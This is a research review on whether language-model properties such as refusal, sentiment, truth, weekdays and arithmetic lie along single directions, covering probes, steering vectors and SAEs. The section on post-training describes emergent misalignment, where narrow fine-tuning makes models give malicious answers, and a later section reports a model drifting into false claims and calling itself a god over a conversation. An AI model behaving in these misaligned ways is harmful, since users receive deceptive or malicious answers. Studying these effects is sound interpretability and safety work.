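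But a property with many labels can still lie along a single direction. Lee and colleagues list the release dates of books as a linear property in Llama 2 and Pythia models, although there are many possible dates. Days of the week need a second dimension because they repeat, not just because there are seven of them.

### Whether the model refuses, and whether it is right

A model can refuse in thousands of ways, and an experiment usually counts them all, while the only correct answer to 37 + 15 is 52. Many more outputs therefore count as success for a steering vector meant to cause refusal than for one meant to produce the right sum.

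The difference between refusal and reasoning narrows when researchers score them in more similar ways. Joad and colleagues found that one direction only partly controls refusal in Llama and Qwen when refusal is scored by the reasons the model gives. Zhang and colleagues found that one direction can increase how often a model reflects on its work, a measure of reasoning that ignores whether the reflection helps.

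So some of the apparent contrast between refusal and reasoning is really a contrast between starting a behaviour and getting its content right.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

The clearest case of a label changing the answer is a small model that learned to play Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the model only on lists of moves, then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and non-linear ones did well, so the model seemed to represent the board non-linearly.

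In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used the same model but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Probe | Labels | Earliest layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
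| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

Always guessing the most common state of a square at that point in the game is correct 61.8% of the time, so the linear probes for colour learned little in the earliest layer.

A simplified version shows why the labels matter. Let the first number in an activation be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let the second be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Black discs have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both colours average (0, 0), so a difference in means finds nothing, and no straight line separates them. A probe can read whether a disc belongs to the player about to move from the first number alone, but to get the colour it has to multiply the two numbers, which is a non-linear step.

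The model also uses this representation. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner in it by adding a vector to the activations, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 2.72 errors without the change and 0.10 with it, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues' more complicated non-linear method. The directions don't explain everything the model does, though, because late in the game it often got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where it got the full board right.

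*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that probes for "my piece" worked better than probes for colour, even in a model with only one layer.

Any claim that a property is non-linear could reflect a poor choice of label. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a model that computes gravity and stores the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher looking for distance would call the representation non-linear, but the formula for gravity uses the squared distance.

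The choice of label also mattered for addition. Feucht and colleagues understood how Llama adds months only when they looked for the sum, 14, instead of the resulting month, February. Even with the better label, the sum lay on several circles, and steering it took ten directions. The right label can make a representation readable without reducing it to one direction. Researchers may still lack the right labels for longer reasoning, since they rarely know which intermediate results a model keeps.

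### Why the number of SAE features is not the number of dimensions

Joad and colleagues found nearly 900 SAE features shared by all eleven kinds of refusal. Features can far outnumber the dimensions they span, so this count doesn't show that refusal takes up many dimensions. If an SAE had a separate feature for each day of the week, all seven could lie in the two-dimensional plane of one circle.

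The count also depends on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary might have one feature for refusal, while a larger one might have separate features for refusals about weapons, drugs and fraud, all pointing in nearly the same direction. This is called feature splitting, and it can turn one feature into dozens without any change in the model. Researchers therefore can't directly compare counts from dictionaries of different sizes.

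Absorption creates gaps in an SAE's features. Suppose a model adds (1, 0) for any text about an animal and a further (0, 1) if the animal is a dog, so a text about a dog has the activation (1, 1). An SAE could describe this activation with two features, "animal" and "dog". But training penalizes the SAE for every feature it uses, so it gets a lower penalty by using one combined feature that points along (1, 1). The "animal" feature then stays inactive on dogs, although the model's animal direction is still present. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model has no general direction for animals.

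An SAE also leaves part of each activation unexplained. This remainder could contain whatever is spread thinly over many directions, which Ma and colleagues' theorem predicts an SAE will discard. Counting features could therefore understate the complexity of reasoning as well as overstate it. Yao and colleagues add that different sets of features can reproduce the same activations, and that penalizing the use of many features reduces this ambiguity but generally doesn't remove it.

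In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors and SAE features match. Across 950 concepts and four steering methods in Gemma 2 2B, the 20 SAE features that contributed most to a steering vector included the one expected for the concept at most 0.4% of the time. Either the vectors work without representing the intended concept, or the SAE's features are a poor standard for judging them. Either way, the number of features in a steering vector is weak evidence of how many directions the property needs.

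### Maps that can find anything

Non-linear methods may find representations that linear methods miss, but they aren't necessarily more reliable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a flexible enough method can find almost any structure in almost any network.

A common test of whether a model carries out a particular algorithm uses two inputs. Researchers run the model on both, copy the activations thought to encode one of the algorithm's variables from the first run into the second, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. To locate the variable, they first train a map that transforms the activations. With a linear map, they can find the variable only if it lies in a flat subspace. A non-linear map lets them search any curved surface as well.

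Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some non-linear map makes the two match. The main assumption is that every input produces a different activation. A sufficiently flexible map can then work like an answer key, identifying each pair of inputs and supplying an activation that leads to the required output.

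In one experiment, Pythia models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. With a non-linear map, the test gave a perfect score even on models with random parameters, which can't do the task. The map failed when the test sentences used names not in its training data, so it had evidently memorised much of what it needed.

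Linear maps were more informative. In a 410-million-parameter model, they came close to a perfect score only after full training, roughly following the model's own progress on the task. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive support for linear representations but say they can't justify the intuition formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

A non-linear probe can compute a value that the model has not computed. If an activation contains 37 and 15, a flexible probe could add them and output 52 before the model has done so. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, but the preference also affects what researchers find. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a large pretrained language model using a non-linear representation of a variable. Such cases may be rare, or researchers may have missed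 them because they mostly look with linear tools.

### A carry that the model does not need

Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the step where Llama 3.1 8B carries a 1 in addition. For 27 + 64, the last digits add to 11, so a person would carry 1 and get 91. Transferring "no carry" from another sum should change the answer to 81.

A map that could only rotate the activations failed to produce this change reliably. A slightly more general linear map in just two dimensions succeeded, but it had combined two unrelated directions. One distinguished sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other changed the answer by ten.

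Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 if a sum has a carry and −1 if it doesn't, and no later layer uses it. The second number is normally 0, but later layers subtract ten from the answer if it falls below −1 and add ten if it rises above 1. A linear map can use the first number as one coordinate and the second minus the first as the other. A sum with a carry has the activation (1, 0), so its coordinates are (1, −1). Replacing the first coordinate with the −1 from a sum without a carry gives (−1, −1), which maps back to the activation (−1, −2). The second number is now below −1, so the answer falls by ten, as it would if the model had been using the carry.

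Ablation gave little sign that Llama needed this subspace. The model answered 99.1% of the additions correctly before the researchers removed both of the subspace's dimensions, and 98.8% afterwards. Removing random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.12% on average. The researchers acknowledge that other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss.

The sentiment direction did much better on the same kind of test. When Tigges and colleagues removed it, their model lost most of its accuracy above chance. The evidence for a sentiment direction therefore doesn't rest only on a method that can join unrelated directions.

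### Several properties, one procedure

The fairest way to compare properties is to study them all with the same procedure. *Context Matters* (Agarwal, Navani and Barez, 2025) did this for hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. According to Lee and colleagues, probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. This suggests that the six have something in common, but all of them are traits or behaviours of the kind researchers already expected to have a direction, and none is a calculation.

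Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared sentiment and truthfulness in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They tested a range of directions given by

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference in means and Σ records how much activations vary within each group. The identity matrix I leaves vectors unchanged, and λ sets how much the variation matters. When λ is very large, w is just the difference in means. When λ is small, w avoids directions along which examples of the same group differ a lot.

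Suppose the difference in means is (3, 1), and within each group the first coordinate has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. With λ = 0, w points along (0.33, 1), 53 degrees from the difference in means. It separates the group averages by 1.41 standard deviations, compared with 1.10 for the difference in means, so w is the better probe even though the averages differ along (3, 1).

The researchers compared steering along these directions, with strengths set so that each direction had the same effect on the model's predictions for neutral sentences. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference in means than those that worked best for probing. Reading and writing directions therefore differ even for these two supposedly simple properties.

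Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for comparing methods of detecting and steering concepts, and found that simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Difference in means was a strong baseline. This is a reason not to assume a property is complicated just because an SAE handles it badly.

However, simple methods don't work equally well for every property. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 families of yes-or-no concepts in five models. The more accessible a concept was to the model's output step, the better steering worked, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Every concept was yes-or-no, so the differences in steering success can't come from comparing yes-or-no properties with many-valued ones.

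Average results can also hide failures. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that steering works on average but is unreliable for many behaviours. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steering vectors from all seven types of prompt had the desired effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual examples.

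*SteeringSafety* (2025) comes closer to the comparison this split requires, because it includes reasoning alongside harmfulness and hallucination. It tests five steering methods in one framework on 17 datasets. But comparing steering methods doesn't show how many directions each property needs.

### Setting a value and calculating a new one

The best evidence that the methods don't produce the whole difference comes from Poulis and colleagues' truth probes. The truth direction for simple facts transferred poorly to longer counting tasks, even though the labels and the type of probe stayed the same.

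Part of the supposed contrast between refusal and arithmetic may be a difference between setting a value and calculating a new one. On the weekday circle, adding five times Friday's vector to any day's vector gives a result within 12 degrees of Friday, closer to it than to any other day. If the model takes the day from the angle, as Engels and colleagues found in Mistral, adding this fixed vector should make it treat any day as Friday, much as adding one vector can make a model refuse. No fixed vector can move every day forward by five, because the change needed depends on the starting day.

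An experiment could separate these possibilities by asking the same three kinds of question about each subject.

| Subject | Yes or no | Which value | Calculate from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | does the model refuse? | which of eleven reasons does it give? | give the reason that fits the request |
| Sentiment | is the review favourable? | which of 27 emotions does it express? | reverse the reviewer's opinion |
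| Weekdays | is it the weekend? | which of seven days is it? | move forward five days |
| Addition | is the sum even? | which number is the sum? | add 15 to the first number |
| Code | is the variable positive? | what is its value? | carry out the next line |

Researchers would use the same models throughout and include only questions that the models can answer. For each cell of the table, they would use the same method to find subspaces of one, two, three, five and ten dimensions, then test them on new examples. They would measure the effect of changing each subspace as a share of the effect of replacing the whole activation, while keeping the side effects on neutral text equal. They would also ablate each subspace, and they would repeat the search on an untrained model to catch structures produced by the method itself.

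If the methods alone produced the split, the subjects in any one column should need similar numbers of dimensions. If models represent refusal more simply than addition, refusal should need fewer dimensions than addition even when the questions are of the same kind. The last column would also test whether a task that requires calculation must use several directions. Reversing an opinion requires calculation because the result depends on the original opinion, but it might still take only one direction, since the researcher could move each activation to the opposite side of the midpoint.

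## Why might a model put one property on a line and spread another?

Research methods explain only part of the difference between refusal and arithmetic, so the rest probably comes from how training works and what a model has to compute. Most of the proposed causes explain why a property would lie along a line, and fewer explain why one would be spread across many features.

### The training objective

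The last step of a language model is linear. Every token y in the vocabulary has an output vector u(y), and the model scores the token by multiplying it with the final activation x. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y) = e^(x·u(y)) / Σ e^(x·u(y′)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" cancels the sum, which leaves

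log(P(queen) / P(king)) = x·(u(queen) − u(king)).

The relative probability of the two words therefore depends only on how far x extends along one fixed vector. If the right-hand side is 2, "queen" is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as "king". Lee and colleagues trace this derivation to Kiho Park and colleagues, who used it in 2024 to connect reading and steering directions.

The derivation gives a direction for one pair of words, but doesn't show that "man" and "woman" differ along the same one. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer two reasons why they should. In their simplified picture of language, a text determines some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the person is royal but leaves their gender open. Each combination of concepts corresponds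 to one possible next token.

If the odds of female against male don't depend on the other concepts, the two word differences must have equal projections on every activation that leaves gender open, so they are parallel, at least within the subspace those activations span. But this condition is hard to meet, because the odds in real text differ between, say, nurses and kings.

The second reason needs no such condition. When a text has already settled the gender, the wrong word should have a probability near zero. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so training keeps lengthening the difference between the output vectors of the right and wrong words. Jiang and colleagues proved, for a simplified part of the prediction task, that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model in small steps, brings all these differences toward the same direction as training continues indefinitely. In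 simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. In Llama 2, the vectors aligned in the expected places but much less closely.

Linearity may follow from a model's predictions, regardless of how the model was trained. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, if one model has a linear property, every model with the same output probabilities has it too.

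These explanations cover only the last layer, since the softmax formula contains no other activation. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and that most of the non-linear representations in their review come from the last layer. If the output step were the main cause of linear directions, we would expect nearly the opposite. Park and colleagues' version also needs a pair of words that differ in the concept, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness has no such pair. Jiang and colleagues assume yes-or-no concepts, so their theory can't explain why the seven weekdays form a circle.

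### When one property changes the effect of another

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) derived a condition under which directions align less well. They considered objects that are either circles or squares and either red or blue, and compared the direction from circle to square among red objects with the direction from circle to square among blue ones.

Suppose shape contributes a vector s and the interaction between shape and colour contributes a vector i at right angles to it. The shape direction is then s + i for red objects and s − i for blue ones. If s has length 1 and i has length 0.5, the cosine between the two directions is (1 − 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.6.

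For a simple linear network, Yang and colleagues worked out the cosine at the end of training:

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

Here νₓ is the ratio of the interaction's squared size to that of shape in the inputs, and ν_y is the same ratio in the target outputs. If νₓ is 1 and ν_y is 0.04, α is 0.67. If either ratio is zero, α is 1, and one direction works for both colours.

This account can distinguish between properties, unlike an argument from softmax alone. Truth in affirmative and negated statements has the same mathematical form, with negation in place of colour. In the earlier example about Paris, the false-to-true directions for the two kinds of statement have a cosine of −0.6. Moving a weekday forward by five days, which no fixed vector can do, is an even stronger interaction. But Yang and colleagues' proof concerns two yes-or-no properties, so this extends the theory well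 beyond what they proved.

They also found that directions align better in deeper networks if the outputs involve less interaction than the inputs, and that non-linear steps weaken the alignment. They tested the second finding on Gemma 4 E2B with 18 bilingual concepts, such as the difference between "man" and "hombre". Removing one non-linear step just before the final activation improved the alignment for all 18. Probes transferred at least as well for 17, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point. The theory also predicts that alignment rises towards the last layer, so it doesn't explain why directions are often clearest in the middle layers.

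### How often the words occur together

Models represent some facts linearly but not others, even though recalling either kind involves little or no reasoning. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) linked this difference to how often the facts appear in the training text. The study covered about two dozen relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, in two OLMo models and GPT-J.

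For each relation, such as a country's capital, they looked for a linear map o ≈ Ws + b, where s is a middle-layer activation for the subject (France) and o is the final activation from which the model produces the object (Paris). They then used the map to edit facts, for instance to make a model say that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. Their main measure of linearity is the share of these edits that worked.

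This share had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object occurred together in the training text, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Average success exceeded 90% once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo 1B. The stage of training didn't matter. Relations with enough occurrences were usually linear even in an early version of the model that had seen 41 billion of its roughly 2 trillion training tokens.

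The link between a company and its chief executive, a puzzling exception among simple facts, was one of the less frequent relations. The link between a star and its constellation was an even clearer case, since the two had occurred together only about 21 times on average. With a few examples in the prompt, OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but only 44% of edits worked. A model can therefore recall a fact without a good linear map for it, though in most relations accurate recall came with a good linear map.

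Merullo and colleagues also used linearity to estimate frequency. They used OLMo to learn how the two are related, then estimated how often various names occurred in GPT-J's training text. The estimates were within a factor of ten for 65% of names, compared with 42% when they used only the model's word probabilities and 31% when they always guessed the average. Some estimates were far off, such as one for the constellation Boötes that was 346 times too high.

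None of this shows that frequency causes linearity. Merullo and colleagues did not change the frequency of a fact and retrain the model, and Lee and colleagues list causation as an open question. "Linear" is also broader here than "along a single direction", because the map W is a matrix and may use many directions.

Frequency is a poor explanation for the split between refusal and arithmetic. Weekdays and small numbers are common in ordinary text, yet models arrange them in circles. Frequency may determine whether a model forms a tidy representation, but it doesn't seem to determine its shape.

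### Passing on a decision or working out a value

How the rest of the model uses a property may also affect whether it lies on a line. Elhage and colleagues argued that linear representations are easy to use. A neuron responds to a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, so if a property has a direction, the neuron can pick it out in one step. With a non-linear representation, the model would need several layers to do the same. Lee and colleagues mention a similar proposal from 2023, that networks favor retrieving information "cheaply", but call it largely speculative.

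This argument suggests an explanation for the split, although neither group offers it. A decision to refuse affects the first word of the reply, its tone and everything that follows, so many later computations depend on the same yes-or-no answer. A single number can supply that answer to all of them. Computing 37 + 15, by contrast, requires intermediate values that may be used only in the next step, and combining them into one direction would have no obvious benefit.

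Directions also take up room. Garg and colleagues' bounds show that reading k properties at once with weighted sums takes more dimensions than reading them with a non-linear method, by a factor that grows at least as fast as k/log k. Ignoring constants, this factor is about 4 for ten properties and 22 for a hundred. Adding an offset and a threshold to the weighted sum doesn't reduce the requirement much. This is a further reason to think a model might set aside the extra dimensions for properties that many later computations use.

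If this is right, the outcome of a calculation should be easier to read along a line than the steps that lead to it. Some of the evidence fits. A linear probe can detect in the later layers whether a one-step sum is correct, and one direction can make a model start reasoning even though that direction contains none of the steps.

But a property can need several directions even if the model doesn't use it to calculate. GPT-2 has a circle for the weekdays, yet it does no better than guessing when asked to add days to them, so arithmetic can't be the reason for the circle.

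Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) provide another case that involves no calculation in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They studied how four models represent nested categories, such as Tokyo in Japan, Japan in Eastern Asia, and Eastern Asia in Asia. They covered places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and kept only facts that the models got right.

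Most of the information that affected the models' answers lay in subspaces with relatively few dimensions, one for each subject. In Llama 3.1 8B, moving items from one category to another, such as Paris from France to Germany, worked in 56% of cases on average, compared with 0.1% for random directions. A question with many possible answers can therefore require several directions even when the model only has to recall the answer.

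Sakata and colleagues also found that a property can be easy to read without having much influence. In Qwen3 14B, they could read an organism's category correctly 80% of the time, but changing it worked only 12% of the time. If properties were readable only because later layers use them, such gaps should be rare. This isn't decisive, because the directions may have been the wrong ones for steering. A more direct test would be to train small networks on the same property and vary how many later computations depend on it.

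### Small changes in post-training

A uniform change in behaviour can need very few directions. The best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model further on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to questions that weren't about code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in reasoning models after reinforcement learning and in models without safety training.

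Researchers can produce this effect with a very small addition to a model, called a rank-1 adapter. If a layer normally computes Wx from an input x, the adapter changes the result to

Wx + (a·x)b,

where training adjusts only the vectors a and b. The input determines how much of b the adapter adds, but never any other direction. If a·x is 2 and b is (0.6, 0.8), for example, the adapter adds (1.2, 1.6). As Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, explain, this amounts to a steering vector multiplied by one number.

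*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a single rank-1 adapter can cause broad misalignment, and that the effect occurs in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. Soligo and colleagues used nine rank-1 adapters to misalign the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model.

An adapter that can add only one direction shows that one direction is enough to cause misalignment, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one. Soligo and colleagues therefore looked for a direction shared by differently trained models. They took the difference between one misaligned model's mean activations on misaligned and aligned replies. Removing this direction also reduced bad behaviour in models trained on other datasets and with larger adapters. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* likewise reports that training on different narrow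 tasks changes a model's parameters in similar directions.

Wang and colleagues compared SAE features before and after the extra training. According to the forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, they found an "evil persona" feature that is strongly active in misaligned models. This suggests that the training mostly brings out a character the model could already represent.

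Soligo and colleagues caution that a single direction does not fully describe misalignment. When they trained a single rank-1 adapter, the direction it learned had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with their main misalignment direction. But they found evidence that the two directions share a relevant component and have similar effects in later layers. As with refusal, several directions seem able to produce the same behaviour.

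Training a model on bad medical advice can, surprisingly, make it misaligned in general. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a model can learn to give only bad medical advice, and that this narrow behaviour has its own direction, but learning it required an extra term in the training objective. General misalignment was more stable and efficient, and it fitted the training data better.

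A reader of *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a LessWrong post on the same work, suggested a reason. A model that misbehaves only on medical questions must first recognise them, and it incurs a large penalty whenever it fails to. A model that always misbehaves avoids this penalty because it doesn't need to tell the questions apart. The explanation is speculative but plausible, and it is consistent with the results of another paper. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 training schedules on one model and dataset, and found none that fitted the narrow task equally well with less damage to the model's general behaviour.

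Other results suggest the change may be less uniform. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models after training on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is brittle. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. The paper also reports only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

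Even so, the experiments make it plausible that post-training tends to produce simple directions for refusal and for a chatbot's usual character. Post-training can't explain the sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, which had none. It can also improve mathematical reasoning through a few small vectors, but these seem to draw on calculations the model can already do. Post-training could therefore explain why a single direction can put a model into a reasoning mode, but not how the model carries out the steps.

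### Lines that bend

Curved arrangements may come from ordinary directions whose strengths depend on each other. Suppose an activation is a₁c₁ + a₂c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are directions at right angles. If the strengths a₁ and a₂ can take any positive values, the activations fill a quarter of a plane. If a₁² + a₂² must also equal 1, the activations lie on an arc. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as a sum of straight parts, whose strengths vary freely, and curved parts like this arc.

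They also propose separating the two with the tangent, which is the direction of a line or curve at a given point. For example, if the activation (3, 4) lies on a straight line from the origin, the tangent is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation's projection onto it is 5, its full length. If the activation lies on a circle around the origin, the tangent is (−0.8, 0.6), and the projection is 0. Projecting an activation onto its tangent therefore keeps the straight parts and removes the circular ones.

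Mackey and colleagues tested this on a small network with activations of 16 numbers. The network had to add with wrap-around at 53, as a clock wraps around at 12, and also reproduce a list of eight numbers. It used two circles for the addition. When the researchers kept only the tangent part of the activations, the network could still reproduce the list, but its additions were no better than guessing. When they kept only the rest, it could still add but could no longer reproduce the list.

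The researchers then trained an SAE on this network. Six of its 28 features handled the list. The other 22 covered the surface formed by the two circles, which lies in a four-dimensional space, so SAE features can far outnumber the dimensions they span.

In three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, most of the interpretable content was in the tangent part, except in tasks with a known curved structure. But the tool that measured this content is linear, so it may have missed curved information. Mackey and colleagues also acknowledge that the clean result in the small network depended on nearly perfect circles and plenty of room.

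This account explains the difference between sentiment and weekdays fairly well. A review can be favourable to any degree, so its strength along the sentiment direction can vary freely. A weekday's two coordinates must stay on the circle, or they no longer identify a day. The account explains why the shape curves once the strengths depend on each other, but not why they depend on each other. One possible reason is the repeating order of the days.

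Lack of room probably doesn't explain why the weekdays lie on a circle, since Garg and colleagues' theorem implies that a model has ample room to give each weekday its own direction. Room may matter more in long calculations, which could require a model to keep many intermediate values at once. This is an inference, because the theorem doesn't establish how many values a real calculation needs.

### Which causes could explain both halves?

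The training objective, frequency and post-training mainly explain why some properties lie on a line. Softmax favours linear structure in the last layer, frequent facts tend to have linear maps, and post-training can change behaviour uniformly with a few vectors. None of these explains why a common, well-learned property such as the day of the week would need a circle. Strengths that depend on each other explain the circle, but not why a calculation would take several steps.

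Two accounts could explain why a model puts some properties on a line and spreads others. In the first, the difference depends on how much a property's effect changes with other properties. Exact mathematical results support this account, but only for much simpler networks and properties. In the second, the difference depends on whether later layers use a finished decision or intermediate values. This account is less well supported, because it is mostly an inference from Elhage and colleagues' argument about how easily later layers can read a property.

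Llama's truth directions for affirmative and negated statements start out opposite and become nearly the same in later layers. This could be because the interaction between the fact and the negation weakens with depth, as Yang and colleagues' theory predicts, or because the model finishes combining them and passes on one answer. Researchers could test this by keeping the interaction fixed in a small network and changing only how many later computations use the result. If the directions became more alike as more computations used it, that would favour the second explanation.

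## Does a direction stay the same when the prompt or the training changes?

Truth directions change from one layer to the next, but a developer can allow for that by always reading the same layer. It is harder to plan for further training, long conversations, or subjects that the original examples didn't cover. Experiments suggest that a model often keeps the information through such changes, but a direction found earlier can become less accurate or even point the wrong way.

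### After further training

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested whether the direction that separates reasoning questions from recall questions survives reinforcement learning. At least one training method, DiRL, finds such a direction once and relies on it throughout training. Nabi studied Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 1,024 numbers per activation, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions.

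Before the training, the difference in means at layer 18 classified 99.75% of the questions correctly, with an AUROC of 1.00. A linear probe with all 1,024 weights did exactly as well. Nabi takes this as evidence that the distinction is effectively one-dimensional. But a linear probe also reduces each activation to one weighted sum, so the result shows only that the difference in means was as good as the best linear classifier.

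The direction may not have much to do with reasoning either. In an earlier version of the test, question length alone gave an AUROC of 0.994, because the mathematics problems were longer. Matching the lengths lowered this to 0.66, but a classifier that used only word frequencies still reached 0.991. The direction may mostly separate mathematical vocabulary from trivia vocabulary.

Nabi then examined a public version of the model trained with reinforcement learning on maths word problems. Across the 28 layers, the new difference in means had an average cosine of 0.453 with the old one, an angle of 63 degrees. The lowest cosine was 0.17, around layer 15. Some difference is expected when many directions separate the questions equally well. Even before this training, the cosine between the difference in means and the probe weights was only about 0.73 near layer 15. But 0.17 is far lower, and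 the activations for the same questions had also changed considerably, especially in the last layers.

A new probe fitted to the trained model still had an AUROC of 1.00, so the information had survived. Nabi tested each direction on the model it came from, so this result doesn't show whether the old direction would still work on the trained model. Suppose the two groups' averages are 10 apart in the trained model, and the old direction has a cosine of 0.45 with the line between them. The averages are then 4.5 apart along the old direction. If projections within each group follow a bell curve, the old direction has an AUROC above 0.99 when the standard deviation is 1, but only about 0.74 when it is 5. A developer would therefore have to test the old direction on the trained model, and probably choose a new cut-off.

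Training can also change whether a direction affects behaviour. *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) studied explanation by analogy in seven base models and their chat versions. Xu subtracted the average activation on requests for a technical explanation from the average on requests for an analogy, then added the difference to the models' activations while they answered neutral requests. Another model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for analogy quality, fluency and relevance to the question. The table shows the combined scores after steering.

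| Models | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, three sizes | 1.36–1.88 | 3.52–3.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.35 | 3.12 |
| Qwen 2.5, three sizes | 2.57–3.05 | 3.14–3.23 |

Xu concludes that every base model has the direction but that training on instructions makes it usable. Qwen's developers had already mixed instructions into the earlier training, which would explain why its base models scored higher. The direction also changed less in Qwen, where the cosine between the base and chat versions of the direction was 0.94–0.97, compared with 0.37–0.66 in Gemma.

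The scores exaggerate the contrast because they are harmonic means, which a single low rating pulls down sharply. The Gemma base models got only about 1.2 for addressing the question, with or without steering. With that rating, an answer rated 4 on the other two measures would score just 2.25. Finding a direction in every base model is also weak evidence, since taking a difference in means always produces one.

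Xu's measurements of next-token probabilities are more convincing because they don't depend on the model following instructions. Steering changed these probabilities much less in the Gemma base models than in the chat versions (at most 0.018 on a standard measure, against 0.086 or more). *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* describes a similar case, in which a concept is present in the activations but doesn't line up with the model's output step, so adding a difference in means has little effect. Xu tested only one rhetorical habit, and other properties may behave differently.

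### During a conversation

A direction can reverse within a single conversation, without further training. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They paired each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and trained a linear probe to tell from the activation at the answer whether that answer was factually correct.

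The margin used to follow the direction through a conversation is the probe's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, summed over the questions. If the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores change to −1 and 2, it adds −3, because the probe now favours the wrong answer.

The researchers first told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The margin on new questions became negative within a few exchanges. The probe might have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers trained another probe on data that included opposite-day examples. This one had to identify the correct answer both with and without opposite day.

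This more robust probe also reversed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed one conversation about whether the model was conscious and another about the spiritual power of chakras, in which the model eventually described itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same on general questions but became negative on questions about each conversation's topic.

The model's answers changed along with the margin. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero, and on questions about its own consciousness from 86.4% to 36.4%. On general science questions, it fell only from 99% to 95%. The correct answers about consciousness are open to dispute, so the chakra conversation is the clearer case.

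Lampinen and colleagues think the model was adapting to a role. In a scripted argument between two language models, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each side. It changed much less after the model had apparently written a science-fiction story, where the fiction was explicit. The direction might therefore have a constant meaning, such as "correct for the character who is speaking", which matches the truth only in ordinary conversations. This would resemble the Othello model, whose representation of the board looked non-linear until researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "yours". The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

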